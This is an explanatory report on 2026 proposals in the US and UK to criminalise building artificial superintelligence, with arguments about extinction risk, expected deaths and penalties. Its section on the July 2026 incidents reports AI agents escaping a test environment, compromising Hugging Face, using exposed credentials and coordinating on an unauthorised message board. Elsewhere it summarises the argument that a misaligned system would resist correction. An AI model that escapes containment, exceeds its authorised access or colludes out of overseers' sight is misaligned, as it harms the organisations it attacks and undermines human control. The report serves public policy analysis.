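# Proposals to restrict or imprison AI developers because their systems could cause human extinction

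## The proposals and where they stand

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that would outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks. In September 2026, US and UK legislators proposed to make developing it a crime. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that its penalties reach 20 years in prison. In the UK Parliament, the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI, a non-profit, wrote the bill and warns of an "extinction risk" from superintelligent systems, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI's draft sets a maximum sentence of life in prison. By early December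 2026, neither bill had become law.

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind today build frontier AI, the usual term for the most capable systems at a given time. The line between frontier AI and superintelligence is not clear. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reported that when OpenAI released its model Astra in September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a looser term for AI that roughly matches people across the board. President Trump has since renamed the whole technology "Super Intelligence", which adds to the confusion. A legislator who wants to forbid superintelligence therefore has to define it, and the two bills define it differently.

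The argument that AI could cause human extinction starts from how developers make these systems. A company trains a frontier model by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well. Nobody writes the behaviour by hand, and nobody can yet tell from the weights what the system will aim for in a new situation. If a superintelligent system ended up with different aims from its makers', it would have reason to resist correction, because having more resources and staying switched on would help it achieve almost any aim. It would also plan better than people do, so they would probably lose. Humanity might then die because it stood in the way or because the system used up what people need to live. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* quotes a post by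 Evan Hubinger, who works on this problem at Anthropic, that put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at above 10%. Other researchers reject one or more steps in this argument, and no experiment can measure the probability directly.

Talk of "jailing AI developers" conflates measures that differ legally and morally. A ban makes it a crime to build a certain kind of system from a future date, so developers who stop by then commit no crime. Restrictions on what developers may use or study take effect earlier and are milder. The state limits developers' computing power, requires a licence or forbids certain research, and only people who evade these limits face prison, if anyone does. Both bills combine a ban with restrictions.

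Neither bill could satisfy a demand to jail particular executives or engineers for models they have already trained. The US Constitution forbids Congress to pass ex post facto laws, and Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the UK, forbids punishment for an act that was not an offence when the person committed it. A prosecutor could charge someone over a past training run only with an offence that already existed at the time. However, the US bill would forbid people to possess a banned system as well as to build one, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) pointed out. A company that kept such a system after the law took effect could therefore break the law without training anything new.

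### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea that people might use force against AI developers to prevent extinction dates back to at least 2005, when the AI researcher Hugo de Garis published *The Artilect War*. He forecast that humanity would split later this century over whether to build "artilects", his word for godlike artificial intellects. The Cosmists would want to build them, while the Terrans would rather kill the Cosmists than accept the risk that artilects exterminate everyone. De Garis expected the resulting war to kill billions of people. He thought the Terrans' reasoning was coherent but did not recommend acting on it, and his own sympathies leaned towards the Cosmists.

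Ben Goertzel is an AI developer whose own work such reasoning would stop. His 2010 blog essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, disputed the position of the group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Goertzel paraphrased the "Scary Idea" as the claim that anyone who built advanced AI without strong guarantees of safety would very probably cause human extinction. He rejected this idea and went on trying to build such AI. Neither the essay nor the idea it disputes is a proposal for a law.

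By 2024 the idea had reached draft legislation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, had called in *TIME* in 2023 for a worldwide halt to large training runs, and a report that the consultancy Gladstone AI wrote for the US State Department raised the possibility of jail for publishing model weights. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have created a federal agency for frontier AI, sorted systems into tiers of concern, largely by the amount of computation used to train them, and required permits, backed by criminal penalties, for work on the most worrying ones. Under this licensing scheme, a developer who satisfied the agency could carry on, whereas the bills of 2026 would not let a developer of superintelligence continue.

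That year, supporters and opponents of a much milder bill argued publicly over whether it could put developers in jail. California's SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Their developers would have had to adopt safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down and certify their compliance to a new state body. Early versions required this certification to be made under penalty of perjury, which is a felony in California. Opponents in the venture capital industry warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how other people would misuse their models. Wiener called this false. Perjury means wilfully stating something one knows to be untrue, so a developer who made an honest mistake about a model's safety would not have committed it.

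Wiener was right about the bill's text, although a company's staff might reasonably have disliked signing a sworn statement about how a system nobody fully understands would behave. In August 2024 he replaced the perjury clause with civil penalties. The legislature passed the amended bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His stated objections, none of which concerned prison, were that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting.

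In 2024, a bill's sponsor quickly denied the accusation that it would send developers to jail. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Prominent AI scientists signed the statement, which did not mention prison sentences. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office about the US bill, announces prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It likens the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

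### The incidents of July 2026

The leading AI companies had a run of accidents between the Future of Life Institute's statement and the two bills. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models had escaped from a controlled environment where the company was testing their hacking skills, and had compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* adds that OpenAI's later review found the models had also used publicly exposed credentials on other services. The systems were agents, which are copies of a model that carry out long tasks on their own. In August an investigation by METR, a non-profit evaluator of AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

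Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had reached the internet and compromised the infrastructure of three organisations. The cause differed from that in the OpenAI case, which affects how much one can conclude. According to Mondaq, Anthropic's models got out because the company and its testing partner had misunderstood each other about the set-up, not because the models had tried to escape. Meta reported a similar incident.

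Sanders and Casar built their announcement of 3 September around these events. Their press release quotes the agents' messages to one another, including "We should obey collective", and cites the companies' earlier promises. OpenAI and Meta had said in 2025 that they would halt development if their technology exceeded their ability to operate it safely, and Anthropic had made a comparable commitment in 2023. The sponsors claim that this condition has now been met and that the companies have not stopped. The incidents support part of that claim, because developers lost control of systems far short of superintelligence under test conditions they had designed themselves. They are weaker evidence for extinction, since the agents were trying to succeed in an evaluation and people contained them afterwards. The claim that AI could cause human extinction still depends on the general argument about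 aims and power, which the incidents illustrate but do not prove.

In Britain, the incidents gave campaigners an occasion to press for restrictions they already wanted. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* appears to have existed as a draft by May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and the organisation had been lobbying Parliament for longer. Parallel Parliament (2026) records a House of Lords debate on 29 January in which Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who thanked ControlAI for its support, asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Fortune (2026) reported that by the end of July more than 125 UK lawmakers backed a ControlAI campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Ministers had been non-committal. In a written answer of December 2025, reproduced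 in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the junior minister Kanishka Narayan said that there was considerable debate and uncertainty about superintelligence but that the government had to take the possibility seriously.

### The US bill before and after the midterm elections

The US bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar's House version, H.R. 10538, is dated 24 September, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both were still in committee in early November.

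Few observers expected anything else. Cappelletti noted that Republicans controlled both chambers and had struggled to agree on even much narrower rules for AI. The day before the bill was introduced, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI". His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, so the bill's federal approval system contradicts current policy even without the ban. Sanders seems to have been thinking about the election from the start. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he told Wu (2026) in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*.

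On 3 November the Democrats won both the House and the Senate. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original sponsors of the House bill, asked her party to make pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence the top of its agenda for the first day of the new Congress. On the same ballot, voters in many places had rejected AI data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* attributed the hostility to data centres largely to electricity bills, noise and other local nuisances, so these votes are not evidence of voters' views on human extinction. Sanders nevertheless came close to treating the results as a mandate for the bill in a Senate speech on 2 December, when he said that voters had responded well to policies against the advance of AI "in every part of this country", as Phillips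 (2026) reported in *Call Me A Radical*.

The newly elected Democratic majorities take their seats in January 2027. Democrats will then chair the committees and can hold hearings and votes. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends, so Sanders and Casar will have to introduce theirs again. Trump will still be president and can veto whatever Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which would require many Republican votes.

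In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He called it "a really important priority" and thought it might attract some Republicans. The timing was partly due to new evidence. According to Reason, METR had just estimated that progress by Anthropic's models on clearly defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed since the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to the company's use of AI in its own research. A law confined to recursive self-improvement would cover far less than the September bill. But when the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar referred to the September bill, so the skinny bill does not seem to have been drafted. In his December speech, Sanders demanded both a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

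### The UK bill and the government's alternative

Sobel presented his bill on 8 September. The government made clear the same day that it would not support it. Ministers were, however, "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the ban. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

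That refusal matters more in Westminster than a similar one would in Washington. Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, meaning that an individual MP introduced it rather than the government. Such bills compete for few sitting days and rarely become law without the government's goodwill. MPs often use them to draw attention to a problem. Parliament listed the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for 13 November, but that debate almost certainly did not take place. On 19 November the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake opened a debate on the risks of advanced AI, which both he and Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described as the first on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber. That description would be wrong if MPs had debated Sobel's bill six days earlier. Lake asked for binding rules on the most powerful systems and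 limits on what he called runaway machine intelligence, and he wanted Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement.

Burnham has since moved some way in this direction, without adopting a ban. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He was relying on a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter as saying there is "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". Burnham has proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 will agree during the British presidency. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four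 guardrails, which do not include a criminal offence for developers: human control over AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit with protection against misuse.

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee have made a stronger proposal. They want an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator with legal powers to pause high-risk training, forbid the deployment of a system and suspend services whose risks nobody can control, as Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports. The committee's plan differs from Sobel's bill in who would decide. Ministers would set the level of acceptable risk and a regulator would apply it case by case, whereas ControlAI wants Parliament to rule out superintelligence in advance. The committee's plan looks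 more likely to become law because it is closer to what the government already says it wants.

### Supporters, opponents and the public

The support that attracted the most notice in the United States came from current employees of AI companies, several of whom endorsed the bill by name. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who does safety research at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and objected to gambling on the result. Speaking only for himself, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. Global News reported their statements alongside the case of Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic a few weeks earlier, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". These people know the technology and have something to lose by speaking. But they are a small number out of many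 thousands of employees, so their statements show that some insiders take the danger seriously without showing how many do.

Their employers have made different proposals. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that his company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and he called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself. The same day Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each new threshold of capability, under standards that all companies share. Phillips reports both statements and says that others in the industry immediately criticized Amodei's proposal. Rules of this kind would still let a company that meets the conditions build superintelligence, which the Sanders bill would not allow.

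Opponents of the bill object for different reasons. The Trump administration sees AI as a race against China and fears that a pause would hand over the lead. Sanders replies that avoiding the most dangerous AI will take cooperation between the two countries, and he compares the task to nuclear arms control during the Cold War. The libertarian magazine Reason objects to how the bill is drafted. It reads the bill as punishing people for what a system could do rather than for harm it has done, and as outlawing AI that the leading companies already run. Some critics reject the premise and regard talk of extinction as another form of advertising for the industry, which distracts from the harm AI does now. A man who said he had terminal lung cancer replied to Ansari's post on X, asking her to reconsider because medical research with AI might save his life.

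The British government belongs on neither side of this quarrel. It accepts much of the warning and declines the remedy.

Public opinion appears to favour a ban, though the evidence is limited. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, 60% supported outlawing the development of AI "smarter than humans". In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until developers prove it safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The American figure combines people who would ban superintelligence permanently with people who would accept it on conditions, so it overstates support for a permanent ban like the one Sanders proposes. Campaigning organisations commissioned both surveys, and both came before the incidents of July 2026, which may have hardened opinion. Neither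 question mentioned prison, and someone who supports a ban may have in mind a fine on the company or an order to switch the machine off rather than a 20-year sentence for the engineer.

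## The argument from extinction risk to prison

Campaigners who want to imprison developers of superintelligence seldom write out their full reasoning. Taken together, their statements amount to the following argument.

1. Building superintelligence carries a serious probability of killing everyone.
2. The people at risk have not consented to it.
3. The state may forbid people to impose grave risks on others.
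4. Penalties that come after the harm cannot work, because nobody would be left to impose them.
5. The law must therefore act beforehand, with a threat strong enough to outweigh the rewards of building superintelligence.

Prison enters the argument only at the last step, which requires more assumptions than it appears to. A law can act beforehand without jailing anyone, for instance by letting a regulator refuse a licence or seize a company's chips. Someone who believes that superintelligence might kill everyone, and that the state is entitled to prevent this, has a reason to want some law of that kind. To support prison, they must also believe that the rewards would tempt developers to evade milder measures and that lighter penalties would not deter them.

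### Which premises the campaigners use

Sanders and Casar claim that AI threatens everyone's life and that nobody asked the public about it. When he introduced the bill, Sanders called AI "an existential threat to humanity" and said that a driver racing towards a cliff should brake, according to a copy of his press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. In his office's earlier release, he said that the world's people must determine humanity's future, not "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". The sponsors offer little argument for the penalty beyond their comparison with nuclear weapons. That comparison supports the claim that a state may punish people for making something before it has hurt anyone, but it cannot show that superintelligence is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon.

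The sponsors could also argue for the ban without relying on extinction. Casar warned of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI", and Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. A voter who thinks machines will never kill everyone might still want the ban to prevent that. But the case for acting beforehand is then weaker, because courts would survive a failed coup and could punish whoever was behind it.

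ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, argues mainly that waiting is futile. In *Taking control*, a paper addressed to the UK's AI safety summit of 2023, Miotti (2025) criticised the voluntary policies under which AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities. Such policies treat a model as safe until an auditor shows that it is dangerous. Miotti objected that intervening only once the danger is real "does not work in the case of extinction-level risks", and he wanted companies to prove safety before they build, as he says other high-risk industries must. In Westminster, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* appeals to national and global security, and its draft bill defines superintelligence by the damage it could do to British security, so an MP can support both without believing that humans will go extinct.

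Yudkowsky hardly needs any premise but the first, because he holds it in its most extreme form. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. If that is nearly certain, it hardly matters who consented or what the benefits might have been. They propose a treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, would oblige each state to "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence, which in practice would probably mean domestic criminal law. The same website defends using force against states that refuse. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that if any cause could justify limited military action, or even war, saving the human race should. Few AI researchers are as certain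 that such a system would kill everyone.

### Expected deaths

Most supporters of a ban claim a substantial risk of extinction rather than a certainty, so their argument relies on expected deaths, which are the number of people who would die multiplied by the probability that they do. With 8 billion people alive, a 10% risk of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, roughly ten times the death toll of the Second World War. This figure lets someone compare a gamble with a certain loss, but it is not a forecast, since the actual number would be either zero or 8 billion.

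Prison sentences are imposed on individuals, however, and an individual contributes very little to the total. If an engineer's work raises the probability of extinction by one in a billion, it adds 8 expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. The one-in-a-billion figure is only an assumption. If 10,000 people contributed equally to a 10% risk, each would add one chance in 100,000, or 80,000 expected deaths.

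Both results hold only if the work would not have happened without this engineer, but AI companies have plenty of applicants. If *r* is the probability that an equally good replacement would have done the same work, the engineer's net contribution is 8 × (1 − *r*) expected deaths. That is 0.4 if *r* is 95% and zero if *r* is 100%. The contribution is negative if the replacement would have been more careless, and some people who fear extinction give this as one reason for working at AI companies.

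The engineer can use this as an excuse, but it is a much weaker argument against the law. A criminal ban also applies to anyone who would replace the engineer, so if it works, nobody takes the vacant job. Replacements then have to come from countries where the ban does not apply. Suppose a national law stops a project that carries a 10% risk, and there is a 70% chance that a foreign company goes on to build the same system with the same risk. If the 10% figure is right, the law still prevents 30% of the 800 million expected deaths, or 240 million.

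### How good are the estimates?

Some people who build these systems do give figures of that size. Evan Hubinger, quoted by Mondaq, estimated a chance above 10% that every human being will die within a decade. In 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a range of 10–25%, but according to Miotti this was the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, which some people might survive. In September 2025 Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which is even less specific.

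Surveys reach more people and produce lower estimates. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them how probable it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. It asked another group how probable it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause such an outcome, and the median was 10%. The second event is part of the first and cannot be more probable, so the wording of the question shifted the median by about five percentage points, as much as the lower median itself. About 15% of those invited took part. The survey was done before AI agents could do much on their own, and opinion may have changed since.

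Professional forecasters are much less worried. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions about world events) estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The institute later brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for weeks of discussion. By the end, the median was still 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the sceptics. In a population of 8 billion, those medians correspond to 1.6 billion and about 10 million expected deaths.

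One explanation is that some respondents do not know the arguments. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the argument that almost any goal would give a system reason to seek power. Those who knew least about such ideas tended to worry least. This is a fair reason not to average all the answers, but knowing an argument does not show that it is sound, and people who already worry are more likely to read about it.

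The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and say that governments should not use these figures at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways of estimating a probability. The first is to use past cases, as an insurer does with car crashes, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. The second is to calculate it from theory, as astronomers do with asteroid strikes, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, which is usually tested by checking whether a forecaster's predictions come true, but that test hardly works for an event so rare. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such forecasts are feelings expressed as numbers. They add the political principle that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable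 people can reject.

The more common of two replies from supporters of a ban is that a government has to do something, and leaving developers alone is also a gamble. Sanders told reporters that he would accept being called an alarmist if the alternative was to be "asleep at the wheel", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The Labour MP Darren Jones wrote to the prime minister that governments must step in whether or not the warnings are genuine. Jones's claim goes too far. If the warnings were false, the companies might deserve a rebuke for alarming everybody, but there would be no extinction to prevent and no reason to imprison anyone for risking it.

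The better reply concerns the burden of proof. Des Browne, a former UK Defence Secretary, makes it in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* by drawing on the history of the atomic bomb. Before the Trinity test of 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculation, found this extraordinarily unlikely, and went ahead. According to Browne, no one has done the equivalent for superintelligence, and the scientists warning about it say they see no technical means of controlling it. One possible standard comes from the physicist Arthur Compton, who helped lead the bomb project. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had exceeded about three in a million. By that standard, a risk of 0.38%, the superforecasters' estimate, would be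 over a thousand times too high.

Browne's comparison works better as an argument for making developers prove safety than as an argument for prison. Ignorance about a danger is a reason for caution, and a regulator can act on it by withholding permission. But the same ignorance makes it harder to justify sending an engineer to prison for 20 years because their work was so dangerous. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, experts agree that current AI systems cannot undermine human control, although some have begun to show rudimentary forms of the abilities they would need. The estimates therefore concern systems that nobody has built yet, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against the harshest penalties.

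### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying the probability of a disaster by the number of deaths also creates a problem that better estimates would not solve, which Yudkowsky named "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. A stranger asks for your wallet and claims that unless you hand it over, he will use magical powers to kill an unimaginable number of people. You think he is almost certainly lying. But he can always name a number so large that, even multiplied by the tiny chance that he is telling the truth, the expected deaths outweigh the wallet. Anyone who decides only by multiplying would have to give in to every stranger who made such a threat.

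Opponents suspect that the case for jailing AI developers works in the same way. If a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction counts as 8 deaths, a schoolteacher who inspires a future AI researcher might add a one-in-a-trillion chance, or 0.008 of a death. The result becomes absurd once the calculation includes people not yet born. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that at least 10^16 people could live on Earth if it stays habitable for another billion years. The teacher's contribution would then equal 10,000 expected lives lost, and a government that relied on such calculations could justify imprisoning nearly anyone.

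The usual reply is that 10% is not a tiny probability. It is somewhat less than the chance of dying in one round of Russian roulette, which people can refuse to play without exotic mathematics. Yudkowsky has long said that a minute chance of an enormous loss is not a good reason to worry about AI. This reply answers the objection for the project as a whole, but the individual engineer's one-in-a-billion contribution to the risk is still tiny. Defending that engineer's punishment requires arguing that they knowingly joined a group whose combined work was dangerous. The law often punishes people for joining in, but the justification then depends on the size of the group's risk and what the engineer knew about it, not on the 8 expected deaths. For someone who puts the total risk at one in ten million, the objection is correct.

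### The cost of delay

The calculations so far include only the deaths that superintelligence might cause. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that slowing AI down "will cost lives", according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. A calculation can show under what conditions he would be right.

About 60 million people die each year, which is 0.75% of the 8 billion alive. Let *f* be the fraction of those deaths that a safe superintelligence would prevent, by curing diseases for instance. A year's delay then costs 60 million × *f* lives. If the delay lowers the probability of extinction by an amount *d*, it saves 8 billion × *d* expected lives. For people now alive, the delay is worth it only if

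*d* > 0.75% × *f*.

If superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths, a year's delay must cut the extinction risk by more than 0.375 percentage points to save lives overall, for example from 10% to 9.6%. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the threshold falls to 0.075 points. The exact thresholds are slightly lower, because superintelligence would prevent deaths only if it did not kill everyone first. A year of useful safety research might well achieve either reduction.

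Longer delays are harder to justify in this way. ControlAI's plan *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, so that scientists have time to learn how to keep powerful AI under control. At present death rates, 1.2 billion people would die in those 20 years. If building superintelligence now carries a 10% risk of extinction, eliminating that risk saves 800 million expected lives, so the plan saves more lives than it loses only if *f*, the share of deaths superintelligence could prevent, is below about two thirds. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, the risk amounts to 30 million expected deaths. Eliminating it would save fewer lives than a one-year delay would lose if *f* is above about half. Someone can therefore be horrified by 30 million expected deaths and still oppose a pause.

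Nobody knows *f*. Campaigners have a good reason to put it lower than Andreessen does, because a ban on superintelligence need not stop medical AI. Miotti points out that most AI research with concrete uses, such as detecting cancer, has nothing to do with building ever larger and more autonomous systems. Only deaths that superintelligence could prevent and specialised AI could not should count towards *f*. This argument is weaker for the US bill, which also pauses advanced AI short of superintelligence, since some of the paused systems might have been useful in medicine.

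Counting deaths also treats a death at 90 like a death at nine. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom counts years of life instead. He likens developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, because everyone now alive will die anyway. In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, they might permanently keep the low death rate of a healthy young adult and live about 1,400 more years on average. If *p* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, developing it lengthens the average life when (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *p* below about 97%.

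The 97% figure comes almost entirely from the assumed 1,400-year lifespan. If superintelligence added only ten years to the average life, the acceptable risk would fall to 20%. Bostrom's fuller models also account for safety research making progress over time and for each extra year of life mattering less than the one before. In many of these models, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, although Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

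His surgery comparison also raises the question of consent, because a company that builds superintelligence, unlike a surgeon, puts everybody at risk without asking, including people who would much rather have their 40 years. But nobody has asked the dying whether they consent to a ban, and the man with lung cancer who wrote to Representative Ansari plainly did not. Consent alone cannot settle whether to impose a ban, because whatever a government does will impose a risk of death on somebody who objects.

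Bostrom deliberately limits the 2026 paper to people now alive. If future people count too, his earlier work supports delay instead. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that, for a utilitarian, a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of losing humanity's whole future would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The people who would die during a 20-year pause are few compared with all those who might ever live. Most people who want to slow AI down for the sake of the long-term future reason in roughly this way.

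But this argument supports delaying superintelligence, while the US bill would ban it permanently. If superintelligence would eventually make the lives of future generations much better, giving it up forever would also be a great loss to them. The Future of Life Institute's demand for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public support fits the argument better. In practice the two proposals differ less than they seem to, since a later Congress could repeal the ban.

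### Why prison rather than fines

If these arguments justify forbidding superintelligence, at least for a time, economists of law would ordinarily recommend punishing violations with fines. A fine only transfers money, whereas prison wastes years of someone's life and costs the state money. Economists make an exception for offenders who cannot pay, a problem Steven Shavell of Harvard analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Threatening to take more than someone owns deters them no more than threatening to take everything they own, so people with few assets have too little reason to avoid causing great harm. In a 1985 article on criminal law, Shavell argued that prison makes sense where offenders' limited assets make fines too weak a deterrent, particularly when offenders stand to gain a lot and have a good chance of escaping punishment.

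Extinction is the extreme case of a harm too large for those responsible to pay for. US government agencies value preventing one death at somewhat over $10 million. At $10 million per death, the engineer who causes 8 expected deaths would owe $80 million, more than almost any engineer owns. A company that creates a 10% risk of extinction would owe $8,000 trillion, about seventy times what the world produces in a year.

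But a penalty can deter without matching the harm, as long as it outweighs what the offender expects to gain. Take an engineer with $5 million in savings who would earn $20 million in shares by working on a forbidden project, with a 50% chance of being caught. If the state takes everything on conviction, the engineer has an even chance of gaining $20 million or losing $5 million, for an average gain of $7.5 million. Even the heaviest fine the state could collect would therefore not deter the engineer. Adding a 20-year prison sentence would change most people's minds, provided they believed the chance of being caught was really 50%.

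A company cannot be imprisoned, and it may treat a large fine as a fee for carrying on. Under ControlAI's draft, a company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with further fines for each day it continues. A firm that expected superintelligence to be worth trillions might accept those fines if the court did not also have to order the system's destruction. The US bill's "corporate death penalty" is harsher, but shareholders would still lose no more than they had invested. This is a reason to punish the people who run the company as well.

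Human extinction would kill AI developers too, so it is unclear why 20 years in prison would deter them if the prospect of their own death does not. Part of the answer is that many of them do not believe in the risk but could be prosecuted anyway. Others may believe in it but expect a rival to build superintelligence if they hold back. Prison is least likely to deter those who think they are doing good. Extinction Bounties' *The Goal*, an essay on a website that proposes financial penalties for dangerous research, concedes that many would-be creators of superintelligence might consider the gamble morally imperative.

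### Damages before the catastrophe

The premise that penalties come too late is true of extinction itself, but developers may cause smaller accidents first. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes that when an AI system causes harm that could easily have been far worse, courts should add punitive damages for the risk of a catastrophe that nobody could have sued over. If the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so because of a weakness that might one day kill everyone, OpenAI would, under this proposal, pay for that danger as well as for the break-in.

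The amount depends on how likely such a warning accident is. If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of everyone on Earth are worth $80,000 trillion, so a one-in-a-million risk of extinction has an expected cost of $80 billion. If the same carelessness has a one-in-ten chance of first causing an accident that someone can sue over, the damages after that accident have to be ten times as high for the developer to pay the full cost on average. That is $800 billion, which only a few companies in the world could pay.

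Weil's proposal would let developers decide which risks are worth taking, and a company that found a safer method would save money by using it. Courts would also estimate the risk after an actual failure, which is easier than estimating it in the abstract. But the scheme works best for small risks. At the 10% that Hubinger and others fear, the damages would again be thousands of trillions of dollars, which no developer could pay. The scheme also depends on smaller accidents happening first, and there will be none to sue over if a system behaves well until it is strong enough to defeat humanity. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and seldom let them exceed nine times the actual damages, so legislatures would have to change the law first.

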